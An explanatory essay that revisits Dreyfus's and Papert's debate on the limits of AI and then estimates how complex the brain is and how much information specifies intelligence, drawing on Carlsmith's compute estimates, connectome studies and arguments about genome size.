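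Language models now interpret this sentence correctly, which Bar-Hillel said no computer program could do. He had reasoned that a machine could not have the necessary knowledge because nobody could write it all down. But he also said that he did not believe machines would ever translate consistently well unless they could learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word". Today's systems do learn, from enormous amounts of text, so nobody had to write the encyclopedia for them.

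His warning about first steps gives no reason to expect AI to fail. The tree-climber comparison is absurd because we know that no tree reaches the moon. Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, instead compared AI with the Wright brothers, whose first powered flight lasted twelve seconds and led to airliners.

### Dreyfus's three forms of human thinking

Dreyfus went further than Bar-Hillel. In 1965 he argued that game-playing, problem-solving, translation and pattern recognition had all run into trouble for the same reason. People avoid these difficulties, he said, because they have three ways of handling information that digital computers lack.

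*Fringe consciousness* is the use of information that one never attends to directly. In one transcript, a chess player says he notices that his opponent's rook has no defender. Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that a player considers fewer than 100 positions in choosing a move, so Dreyfus thought this player could not have found the rook by checking every piece in turn. He thought cues from the whole board had drawn the player's eye to the right area. The player started "counting out" moves and replies only after that.

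*Essence/accident discrimination* is the ability to see what matters in a problem. Dreyfus's evidence here came from Newell and Simon's own comparison between a student and the General Problem Solver. Newell and Simon admitted that nothing in their program corresponded to the way the student went back to correct an earlier step. They called for a little more "hindsight" in the program, but Dreyfus thought the mismatch was as serious as the errors in planetary positions that exposed the flaws in Ptolemy's astronomy. He added that the programmers of a later planning program had done the insightful part themselves, by sorting the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before the machine began.

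*Ambiguity tolerance* lets people make a meaning only as precise as they need it to be. A parent who says "Stand near me" to a child in a crowd can mean "press up against me," while a scientist who says it to another at Los Alamos, where the atomic bomb was developed, can mean "stand a mile away."

To show that these abilities were beyond any digital program, Dreyfus argued that a machine without them would face one of three problems. The first is that too many facts might matter. Someone betting on a horse may need to know that it is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A machine that checked every such fact would never finish, and one that ignored some of them would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. The second is a regress, because a program needs a planning program to pick out the essential facts and operations, and the planning program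 needs one too. The third is a circle, because the meaning of a word depends on its context, which is made up of other words whose meanings are just as unsettled.

He concluded that computers would do well at simple formal tasks and rote association, make only limited progress in complex formal tasks such as chess, and make no progress in everyday language and other informal activities. In his view, significant progress in those areas would require "computers of an entirely different sort", and the brain was the only known example.

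Like Shannon, Dreyfus conceded that a digital computer with enough memory and time could in principle simulate the brain. He thought this didn't help in practice, because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take too long. He also conceded that there was no way to set a limit on how closely clever shortcuts might approximate what people do, and that only experiments could settle how far faster machines and better programs would get. He took the recent slowdown only as a sign that the boundary "may be near", and his confidence that a boundary existed came from the three traps.

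### Papert's reply

Papert answered Dreyfus in January 1968 with a long and scornful draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Papert says he does not mind what Dreyfus concludes about machines, but objects to the quality of the arguments.

Papert first answered Dreyfus's racehorse example. He argued that a machine that leaves out some facts will sometimes do worse than an intelligent human, but so will any human who is not "superhumanly quick-witted, well-informed and objective". Dreyfus had compared the machine with a person who never misses anything, a mistake Papert called the superhuman human fallacy. The objection is sound, because a machine can approximate human intelligence and still lose some bets.

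Against the circle Papert offered a pair of equations:

x + y = 101

x − y = 99

Adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. By Dreyfus's reasoning, nobody could solve them, because one would have to know y before finding x, and x before finding y. But things that depend on each other may still be possible to work out. Papert thought Dreyfus had committed what he called the unthinkable fallacy, which is to conclude that no procedure exists because one cannot think how it would work.

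The equations refute the claim that mutual dependence alone makes a problem impossible for a computer. They do not show that anyone could write equivalent equations for a conversation, and Papert did not say that they did. He called ambiguity a serious practical problem for programs that had to listen to speech, see objects or read texts, but he denied that Dreyfus had found the source of the difficulty.

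Papert's other main complaint was that Dreyfus asked yes-or-no questions about matters of degree and ignored quantities. Dreyfus's idea of computation, he wrote, had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". The "twenty" came from Dreyfus's remark that a checkers program can explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves ahead. Papert put the average number of legal moves in checkers at seven, so looking twenty moves ahead would mean examining 7²⁰ sequences, or about 80 quadrillion. At a millionth of a second each, a single decision would take some 2,500 years. Exhaustive search was therefore impractical for both checkers and chess, and Dreyfus had no basis for saying that a machine could count its way through one but not the other.

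Dreyfus had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". While one of his later papers was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. He protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. A single game proves little about chess and even less about minds, but it shows how quickly a judgement based on current programs could go out of date.

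### Papert's four barriers

In a section of the memo called "The Size of Intelligence", Papert distinguished four things that might stand between researchers and an intelligent robot:

- *Turing barriers* are absolute, because there are things that no finite machine can do.
- *Theory barriers* come from what people do not yet know. The limitation is in the researchers and not in the machine.
- *Economic barriers* stop people from trying ideas that would cost too much. Papert's examples were a project that needs a hundred years of one programmer's work, or a memory of a billion bits.
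- *People barriers* come from the shortage of talented people with the right knowledge and interests.

Dreyfus had cited the slow arrival of print readers, which turn printed pages into computer text, as a typical failure of AI. Papert replied that building one was straightforward in principle, and that the hard part was making it read more cheaply than typists could copy. By 1968, he said, one could buy several dozen kinds. A critic who sees only that a machine is late may mistake an economic barrier for a Turing barrier.

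Papert thought his opponents, including Dreyfus, shared a "faculty theory" with some of AI's most romantic supporters. On this theory, intelligence comes from a special property of the brain. Dreyfus believed that digital computers could not have this property, while the romantics expected it to emerge in machines that had random connections, organised themselves or grew. Papert held an "epistemological theory", on which intelligence comes from knowledge and definable operations on it.

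Papert argued that the epistemological theory almost necessarily implies that a truly intelligent system has to be large. Even a robot that used simple carpenter's tools would need to know about light and shadow, perspective, and the physics of what stays up and what falls over. This knowledge was finite, but it might well be more than one programmer could supply with one IBM 7094, a leading computer of the early 1960s. Papert therefore expected the main obstacles to be shortages of money and people.

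Papert, an early defender of AI, agreed with the critics that intelligence has at least a certain complexity and that the systems of his day were too small. He disagreed about what this implied for larger systems, and his logic was good. If a program fails because its computer is too small, the failure is no evidence of how a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would perform. The programs that Dreyfus discussed had taken less work than writing a new programming language, and Papert suspected that many were full of bugs. He wrote that someone who thought intelligence infinitely difficult ought to dismiss such tiny experiments as irrelevant.

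The same reasoning limits what optimists can conclude from small experiments that succeed. Papert also gave no figure for "large". He derived the claim from an unproven theory of intelligence, so an agnostic could question both his lower bound and Dreyfus's.

He wrote that a real analysis of what digital computers cannot do would have to answer questions about the least time a task must take. One such task is searching a long list of points, each described by a string of binary digits, for those nearest to a new point. Almost nothing was known about the minimum time this requires, he wrote. He and Marvin Minsky had proved that certain simple methods of combining local measurements could never make certain judgements about a whole figure. Such a proof establishes a limit only for the class of machines it covers.

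### What later machines showed

Papert's reply has held up well on the question of small machines. An IBM 7094 had a main memory of about 1.2 million bits. The weights of LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the language models that passed Turing's test, take up more than five million times as much. The model still runs on digital computers, as do the other systems that now converse, translate, and recognise faces and distorted patterns. Dreyfus had put these activities among those that would need an entirely different sort of computer, which was wrong as a claim about performance.

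Hubert Dreyfus was much closer to the truth about the methods of his day. Newell and Simon later turned their approach into a general hypothesis, which Hubert and his brother Stuart Dreyfus discuss. It holds that a system for manipulating symbols by formal rules has everything that general intelligence requires, and that anything generally intelligent must be such a system. But researchers achieved fluent conversation by training neural networks, which learn from examples a great many cues that nobody has listed, rather than by writing better rules for words and facts. In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus had quoted Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which fairly describes a trained network. Both men expected that this might require a new kind of machine.

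One of Dreyfus's arguments helps explain why it did not. He imagined a chemical solution settling into equilibrium while a digital computer solved the equations that describe it. He pointed out that the computer works in separate steps, but this does not mean that the solution does. Similarly, a computer can run a neural network by doing exact arithmetic one operation at a time, without the network having an exact rule for each word. As a transformer processes a sentence, each layer adjusts how it represents each word in light of other words, so it does not need to settle one word's meaning before starting on the next. Dreyfus was right that people could not make everything explicit for a computer, but wrong to conclude that a digital computer had no other way to get the information.

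None of this refutes Dreyfus's account of how people think. Deep Blue won by sheer calculation, so he may still be right about how the player noticed the rook.

Papert's logic was better than his forecast of the obstacles. Money and people mattered enormously, but so did theory. A laboratory with unlimited funds in 1968 would not have known how to design or train a modern language model, and it would have had far too little digital text. He was also too quick to dismiss the romantics, since today's networks start with random weights and organise themselves through training. But these networks can do almost nothing until they have absorbed a vast amount of information, which fits Papert's view that intelligence depends on knowledge and that an intelligent system must be large. Neither he nor the romantics foresaw that a general method of self-organisation might be how a system acquires that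 knowledge.

In a 2012 article on the history of first-step fallacies, Dreyfus credited Bar-Hillel with the name and argued that there was still no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI. The warning applies to current systems too, but digital computers have since gone well beyond the limit Dreyfus predicted for them in 1965.

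## How complex is the brain, and how much of that does intelligence need?

Papert believed that an intelligent system had to be large, but he gave no figure. Neuroscientists have since counted, mapped and simulated enough of the brain to provide figures, and most are enormous. But a brain also has to grow, feed itself and repair itself, so it may be much more complex than intelligence requires.

### Cells and connections

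A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites. If the voltage across its membrane rises far enough, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down another fibre, the axon. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where the spike can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Experience changes the strength of synapses, and many neuroscientists think this is mainly how the brain learns.

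The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly as many other cells, according to Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Each neuron has an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, so the whole brain has about 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That is 36 to 360 synapses for each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights.

Synapses are the closest thing in the brain to a model's weights, but nobody is sure how much information each one holds. Carlsmith cites estimates from a quarter of a bit to at least 4.7 bits. The number of synapses is also uncertain, so the total could be anywhere from 3 trillion to 590 trillion bytes. If each of Kimi K3's weights takes one byte, the brain's synapses might store anywhere from about as much as Kimi K3 to 200 times as much. Recording which neurons connect to each other would take additional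 bits.

Brain cells also vary far more than the units of an artificial network. *Transcriptomic diversity of cell types across the adult human brain* (Siletti et al., 2023) sorted cells by which genes were active in them and found 461 clusters, which it divided into 3,313 smaller ones. A single neuron can have a few dozen of the 200 to 300 known types of ion channel, the molecular gates that let charged atoms through its membrane. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces artificial neural networks back to that simplification. If complexity means the number of distinct mechanisms, the brain is far more complex than any current AI system.

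### One neuron as a deep network

The best-known evidence that single neurons are complicated comes from *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2021). The study used an existing computer model of one neuron from a rat's cortex, the outer layer of the brain. The model reproduces the cell's branching shape and calculates how charge flows through each small segment. The researchers fed random patterns of spikes into the model's synapses and recorded its voltage and output spikes millisecond by millisecond. They then trained artificial networks of different sizes to predict the output from the input.

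As a baseline, they did the same with a textbook neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. A network with a single unit between input and output copied it almost perfectly, but the realistic neuron needed five to eight layers. The successful network in Beniaguev and colleagues' 2020 preprint had seven layers of 128 channels each and accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the neuron's voltage.

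The researchers then removed one type of receptor, called NMDA, from the model neuron. The current that an NMDA receptor lets in depends on the local voltage as well as the chemical signal, so the effect of a spike at one synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. Without these receptors, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units approximated the model neuron about as well, so most of the extra depth was due to this one mechanism.

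By this result, one cortical neuron is equivalent to about 600 to 900 simple artificial ones, according to ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the researchers' own institute. At 900 each, the brain's 86 billion neurons would be equivalent to about 77 trillion simple units. That number is huge but finite, and bigger machines can in principle reach it. ITPro's *The human brain is far more complex than AI researchers imagine* uses the same result to argue that each neuron does the work of a whole network, so that the brain's complexity "suddenly explodes exponentially", but the increase is only a multiplication by up to about 900.

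The size of the imitating network is also an upper bound, because, as the preprint points out, a much smaller network might imitate the neuron equally well but not have been found in training. Nor must a neuron be able to do everything its imitator can. Carlsmith compares this to a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but cannot do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test: teaching a single living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons use this much computational capacity.

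The result raises estimates of the brain's computation much more than estimates of its description length. Carlsmith estimates that running the seven-layer network takes about 20 billion arithmetic operations a second for each neuron. But the network has only about 9 million weights, and the preprint suggests that only the first layer changes when a neuron learns. If neurons of the same type are otherwise nearly interchangeable, a program needs to describe each type only once. A separate network for each of Siletti's 3,313 clusters would bring the total to about 30 billion weights, about 1 per cent as many as Kimi K3 has. The strengths of individual synapses would add to that total. But nobody has shown that neurons of one type are so alike, and differences in their branching could raise the total further.

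The cell in the study came from a rat. If rats have neurons this complicated, the complexity of single neurons cannot by itself explain what people can do and rats can't. ITPro reports that human neurons have far fewer ion channels than the neurons of other animals, which would make them simpler in one respect.

### What wiring maps have shown

A wiring map, or connectome, records which neurons connect to which. To make one, researchers stain a brain with heavy metals, slice it very thinly and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that the corrections took 33 person-years for the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain.

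That map came out in 2024 and contains 139,255 neurons, joined by some 50 million synapses. In September 2026 another team published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,700 neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. Because it includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, researchers can now follow signals from the brain towards the muscles.

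Mammal brains are much harder to map. The MICrONS consortium (2025) mapped about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex and found more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, about ten times as many synapses as in the whole fly brain mapped in 2024. The team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons there while the mouse watched videos. A human brain has more than a million times the volume of the mapped tissue.

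Some of the fly's wiring is easy to interpret. One set of neurons forms a physical ring that acts as a compass, with activity moving around the ring as the fly turns. Mineault explains that flies are born with similar brains, and that their wiring determines much of what they do. Learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. A map of one person's brain would therefore mix the wiring that intelligence depends on with the effects of that person's experiences.

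### Why a map is not a working model

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections between them, and biologists have had a map of them since 1986. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who worked on a project to build one, told him that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does.

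A wiring map shows which neurons are connected and by how many synapses, but not what signals they will send. It leaves out how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it and how each cell responds electrically to its inputs. It also leaves out the effects of the chemicals that drift between cells and change how whole groups of them behave.

This failure is poor evidence that brains are too big to simulate. Even if every neuron in the worm needed a network as large as the one for the rat neuron, simulating the whole worm would take about 6 trillion operations a second, which a single graphics chip can do. Carlsmith agrees that computing power does not seem to be the main obstacle. Researchers lack measurements, and more hardware will not provide them. Still, the failure to model the worm's 302 neurons correctly is a reason to be less sure that a simplified model of the human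 brain's 86 billion would work.

For the fly, modellers have filled the gaps by guessing or by training the model. Mineault describes a 2024 model in which Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same electrical properties. They set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses and multiplying by one constant for the whole brain. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts also became active. The model is crude but it works, which suggests that much of the biological detail does not matter for simple reflexes.

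In March 2026, Eon Systems simulated the 139,255-neuron fly brain inside a simulated body, which walked, groomed its antennae and turned. *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) points out that this fly cannot form memories, because nothing in the simulation changes its synapses. After the male map came out, hobbyists posted videos of fly brains playing computer games. Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most did not really connect the senses to the muscles through the brain. The creator of one, in which a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, said that it was overtrained on a single track and did not work on others.

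Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* how misleading such behaviour can be. They connected the worm's wiring to a fly's simulated body. The worm's neurons received signals from the fly's body, and an artificial network learned by trial and error to turn the worm's motor neuron output into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly, although worms have no legs. The artificial network had learned to compensate for the wrong animal's brain. The simulation matched a fly's behaviour without matching the mechanism that produces it, so a lifelike simulated animal is not in itself evidence that anyone has captured how a brain works.

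A better test is to compare the activity inside the model with recordings from living animals. In 2024 Mason McGill and colleagues took the wiring of the fly's visual system, guessed that its job was to detect movement, and trained a network with that wiring to do so. The network's predictions of each neuron's activity agreed with recordings from real flies. In November 2026 the team presented a model that also covers walking (许, 2026, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*). It links motor neurons to each of the fly's 96 leg muscles and sensory neurons to thousands of bristles and other receptors. When the digital fly turned left or right, some of the neurons that carry signals down from its brain showed patterns like those in living flies. Knowing what a circuit is for made up for many missing measurements, but nobody yet knows this for most circuits in the human brain.

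### How much computation would match a brain?

Carlsmith approached the brain's complexity from another side. He asked how many arithmetic operations a second would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do, if it had the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

- The *mechanistic method* estimates the computation it would take to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce what it can do.
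- The *functional method* starts from a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, such as the early processing of images in the eye, and scales up to the whole brain.
- The *limit method* uses physics. Erasing a bit of information costs a minimum amount of energy, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. One such calculation allows it at most about 2 × 10²² of these operations a second.
- The *communication method* estimates how much communication the brain's connections can carry each second. One version converts this into arithmetic operations by using the ratio between the two in existing computers.

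Carlsmith relied mainly on the mechanistic method. Spikes use a lot of energy, so neurons cannot fire often, and he estimated that they average 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. The brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would therefore receive a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second. In the simplest model, each arriving spike adds a number to the voltage of the next neuron, which takes one operation. He allowed up to 100 operations per spike in case this model leaves something out, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. His separate estimates for learning and for working out when each neuron fires fell in about the same range.

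Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second was more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. He thought there was less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ was needed. He warned that he was not a neuroscientist, that his sample of experts may have leaned towards low figures, and that the software might be very hard to create.

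Other estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain also depend heavily on the level of detail. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating the average activity of groups of neurons would take about 10¹⁵ operations a second, while simulating the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10⁴³.

Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out whether you have enough to build another. The count can show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might use far fewer. So if his estimates are right, they set only an upper bound on the computation that intelligence needs. A critic who argues from complexity needs a lower bound, and cannot get one by showing that the brain does a great deal of computing.

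### Thirty years of a brain, in operations

Some critics might accept Carlsmith's figures but argue that AI systems still fall short of them. We can check this by comparing the computation a brain does in 30 years, or about 947 million seconds, with the computation used to train an AI model. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that the company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, a leading model of 2025.

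| Estimate for the brain | Operations a second | Operations in thirty years | Grok 4's training, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10¹³ | 9.5 × 10²¹ | about 50,000 times as much |
| Middle | 10¹⁵ | 9.5 × 10²³ | about 500 times as much |
| High | 10¹⁷ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | about 5 times as much |

On all three estimates, Grok 4's training used more computation than a person's brain does by the age of thirty. By this measure, current systems are therefore not too small, unless the true figure lies well above Carlsmith's range, which it might. If every neuron takes the seven-layer network to model, the brain performs about 2 × 10²¹ operations a second. Over thirty years that comes to 1.9 × 10³⁰ operations, nearly 4,000 times as many as Grok 4's training used.

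The comparison is incomplete because a baby does not start from random weights. Evolution has already shaped its brain, and the table leaves out whatever computation that took. A model that has used as many operations as a brain also has not necessarily learned as much. If Carlsmith's range is right, the table rules out only the claim that today's machines lack the raw computing power.

Running a model takes far less computation than training it. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which passed Turing's test, performs roughly two operations for each of its 405 billion weights every time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). At ten tokens a second, which is faster than people talk, that is about 8 trillion operations a second, slightly below Carlsmith's low figure for the brain. Five minutes of typed conversation evidently takes no more than that, although a brain does many other things at the same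 time.

### Which details can be left out?

Much of the brain's detail probably doesn't contribute to intelligence, so the brain's complexity alone doesn't show that intelligence is equally complex. A neuron has to copy genes, build proteins, burn fuel and repair damage to stay alive, whether or not the person is thinking. A liver cell does all this too, and its chemistry is also intricate.

Carlsmith suggests a way to separate the complexity that intelligence needs from the rest of the brain's complexity. A process inside a neuron can affect how well a person performs a task only if it affects the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can ignore everything else in the cell. For example, one neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions seems to multiply using the flow of charge in its dendrites. A computer can do the same multiplication without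 simulating that flow.

In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that move the stomach. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron model of part of this circuit and found that very different settings could produce almost the same rhythm, so the exact settings do not matter much for keeping the rhythm going. But Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that some of the cells' mechanisms keep transitions between rhythms smooth, and that most computer models cannot reproduce these smooth transitions. A researcher who tested only the steady rhythm might have dismissed those mechanisms as useless.

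Some glia, which make up most of the brain's cells other than neurons, do more than support neurons, which neuroscientists traditionally thought was their main role. In zebrafish, researchers found glia that track how often the animal's efforts fail and then make it change its behaviour. By one estimate, a cell that is not a neuron uses only about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. Adding glia to a model might not raise the total amount of computation by much, but leaving them out could remove an ability altogether.

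One reply is that nobody knows which details of the brain a model can leave out, and Carlsmith's interviews support it. He found no consensus on how detailed a model of a neuron has to be. Some experts assume that simple models are adequate until someone shows otherwise, while others put the burden of proof on the simple models. Simple models have worked for several well-studied circuits, but those circuits may be unusually simple. Testing whether a detail matters also requires knowing what the circuit does, which nobody knows for most of the brain.

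Artificial networks provide some evidence even if this remains unsettled. Their units add up inputs and apply a simple rule, with no NMDA receptors, glia or ion channels, yet the networks now do many things that once took a human brain. Matching human performance on those tasks therefore does not require the biological detail. Where machines still do worse than people, the cause might be a missing biological mechanism, but it might also be poor training, too little data or a bad design. Matching the brain's mechanisms would require including whatever its cells contribute, and nobody has done this even for the worm.

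## How much information does it take to specify an intelligence?

A full list of the brain's connections would take up trillions of bytes, but children do not inherit this list. A brain grows from a single cell whose genome would fit on a cheap memory stick. Some optimists conclude that the design of an intelligent being has a fairly short description, even if the finished brain is very complex.

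### From genome to brain

In steps, the argument is:

1. A human brain grows from a fertilised egg with a genome about 3 billion base pairs long.
2. Each base pair has four possibilities, so it takes two bits to record. The whole genome takes 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes.
3. With food, care and company, the baby that grows from this egg becomes intelligent.
4. A description of about 750 million bytes is therefore enough to specify a learner that becomes intelligent, as long as growth does not depend on much information from elsewhere.

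Estimates in Carlsmith's report suggest that the brain's synapses store between 3 trillion and 590 trillion bytes. That is 4,000 to nearly 800,000 times what the genome can hold, so most of this information must come from somewhere else. Kimi K3's weights, at one byte each, take up more than 3,700 times as much space as the genome.

Much of the genome may have no function. In *Information content of human intelligence and life*, the mathematician Warren Smith (2006) estimated that the part that codes for proteins or regulates genes holds about 100 million bits (12.5 million bytes), roughly 2 per cent of the whole. He pointed out that closely related species can have very different amounts of DNA. A zebrafish has over four times as much as a pufferfish, with about the same number of genes, and a lily has nearly 40 times as much as a person. Biologists still disagree about how much of the remaining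 DNA does anything. If the functional share were 10 per cent, it would hold 75 million bytes. Whatever the share, it can't exceed the whole genome's 750 million bytes.

Michael Nielsen starts instead from the difference between people and chimpanzees. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, he puts the difference between the two genomes at about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of this concerns the brain, so he assumes half, or 125 million bits. English text carries about one bit per letter after removing redundancy, so this equals some 25 million words, or 30 copies of the King James Bible. A list of the brain's 100 trillion connections, with ten numbers for each, would take about 70 quadrillion bits. Nielsen concludes that the genetic description is half a billion times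 shorter.

That ratio makes the genome seem more compact than it is, because the smaller number describes only how a human brain differs from a chimpanzee's, while the larger describes a whole brain. If we use the entire human genome instead, the ratio falls to about 12 million. The 125 million bits would be enough only for someone who already had a complete description of a chimpanzee. Nielsen admits that the key to intelligence may lie in what the two species share, though he guesses that it doesn't. Moravec's paradox is a reason to doubt his guess, since chimpanzees see and move about very well, and these abilities proved harder to program than logic.

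Smith arrived at a far lower figure of 6 or 81 kilobytes. He reasoned that a cell's behaviour depends on a network of chemical reactions, so the exact sequence of a gene matters less than what its product does. He then estimated how many bits it would take to write the network down:

- He counted 33,000 relevant chemicals, or about 415,000 if every separate segment of a gene plays a part of its own.
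- He assumed that two other chemicals typically affect each one directly, and that 48 bits are enough to record the strengths of all the effects on it.
- With the starting concentrations included, the whole network came to 2.4 million bits on the first count and 32 million on the second.
- He kept only 2 per cent of this, because human and chimpanzee genomes are about 98 per cent alike.

The second step is largely guesswork, and Smith allowed for an error of up to a factor of four in either direction. The last step is weaker still, because it assumes that a 2 per cent difference in DNA makes a 2 per cent difference to the network, although Smith reports in a footnote that only 29 per cent of genes code for exactly the same protein in humans and chimpanzees. Like Nielsen's figure, the result also leaves out everything the two species share. Smith's totals for a whole human, 300,000 to 4 million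 bytes, are more relevant to the genome argument, if his chemistry is right.

| What the estimate covers | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole human genome | 6 billion | 750 million |
| Functional DNA (Smith) | 100 million | 12.5 million |
| Human network of reactions (Smith) | 2.4 million or 32 million | 300,000 or 4 million |
| Difference between human and chimpanzee brains (Nielsen) | 125 million | 16 million |

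### What reads the genome?

In 2010 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued from the size of the genome that about a million lines of code might be enough to simulate a human brain. He estimated that the genome could be compressed to 50 million bytes and that half of this described the brain. The biologist PZ Myers replied in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the brain's design is not in the genome. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he wrote. He saw the program as the development of the organism, in which billions of cells respond to each other and to their surroundings.

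One of Myers's examples was RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids that helps control how cells multiply. Its sequence takes very few bytes to write down, but biologists had to do experiments to find out what it does, because its effects depend on how it interacts with other proteins. Myers thought nobody could simulate a brain without knowing exactly how this protein and all the others work.

This is a good argument that simulating an embryo would be extremely difficult, but it does not show that a brain has a long description. The digits of pi also take a long calculation to produce, yet they have a short description. If development is a fixed process that works on the genome, a description of the brain needs only the genome and the rules of that process, however intricate development is.

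Suppose a video game generates each landscape from a 20-bit starting number. There are about a million such numbers, so the game can produce at most a million landscapes, however elaborate they look. If a player wants a particular arrangement of rivers and caves that takes 100 bits to pick out from all the possible ones, the game almost certainly cannot produce it. Similarly, growth can turn a genome into something that looks much more complicated, but it does not reliably produce a specific useful structure unless the genome or the rules of growth make that structure likely.

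So it matters how much information comes from outside the genome before birth. One source is the laws of chemistry. They apply equally to mice and mushrooms, so they do not explain what is special about a human brain, but a complete description would have to include them. The egg is another. It has a structure of its own, and a human genome in a lizard's egg would probably not grow into a person. Most of the egg's proteins are products of the mother's genes, though, so describing them adds less than one might expect. Chance plays a part too. The full inequality is:

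K(newborn brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(egg and womb) + K(laws of chemistry) + K(chance events) + a constant

Nobody has measured the second term. The fourth could be very large, but a builder can probably ignore most of it. In a second reply, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) objected that each of the cortex's pyramidal neurons is unique, and that the genome does not specify these differences. He argued that a brain whose neurons were all identical would not work. That may be so, but if the differences arise by chance and nearly every baby's brain works, then a program could also produce them by chance. A builder would need to record how every neuron turned out only to copy a particular brain. Kurzweil had similarly described the genome, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, as specifying processes that begin at random and then organise themselves.

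Kurzweil was therefore right that a small genome is evidence of a limited design, but his estimate of a million lines of code does not follow from it. A program that grew a brain from its genome, molecule by molecule, might be short but impossible to run, like the program for perfect chess. A program fast enough to be useful might have to be much longer. Kurzweil replied to Myers that he had never proposed the genome as a way to work out how the brain functions, and had used it only to answer people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code.

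### The newborn and the adult

Myers also compared the genome to the transistors in a computer's processor. The number of transistors does not limit how complex the machine's games and word processors can be, because somebody still has to write that software and load it. The comparison is fair for adults, but it does not count against the genome argument if that argument is only about a newborn, who has yet to receive most of the "software".

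An adult's brain reflects what the person has seen, heard and done, so its description has a further term:

K(adult brain) ≤ K(newborn brain) + K(experience) + a constant

Smith estimates that a person's eyes deliver about 4 × 10¹⁵ bits over 70 years, roughly 700,000 times the capacity of the genome. Much of this visual information is repetitive, and people forget most of the rest.

The psychologist Thomas Landauer tried to measure how much information people retain. He asked people to guess words missing from a passage of prose. They got 48 per cent right if the passage was new to them and 63 per cent if they had already read it in full. He calculated from the ratio of these scores that they had retained about 0.4 bits per word from the earlier reading, or 1.2 bits for each second of reading. Tests with pictures gave 2.3 bits a second. He estimated that a person retains roughly a billion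 bits over a lifetime, assuming a rate of 2 bits a second for 16 hours a day and subtracting what people forget.

Smith criticised the method and thought the true figure was about ten times higher. Even so, 1 to 10 billion bits is close to the 6 billion in the genome and thousands of times less than the low estimate for the synapses. But the experiment measured only how well people remember words and pictures, not how much information it takes to ride a bicycle or calm an angry customer. Smith also thought that people with exceptional memories might store up to 10¹³ bits.

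Critics who call human intelligence complex could mean either a newborn's ability to learn or everything an educated adult can do. The genome argument limits how complex the first can be. The second also depends on upbringing and on a culture that many people built over thousands of years. A description of a newborn would not include the rules of chess or the plot of *Hamlet*. A machine does not need to start with these either, if it can learn them from the same world or from a record of it.

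### Packing a large network into a small one

Newborn animals have some skills they did not learn. A spider can build a web soon after birth, and *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the example of turtles that hatch and head for the sea. Skills like these need working neural circuits, but in many animals the genome is too small to list all the connections between neurons.

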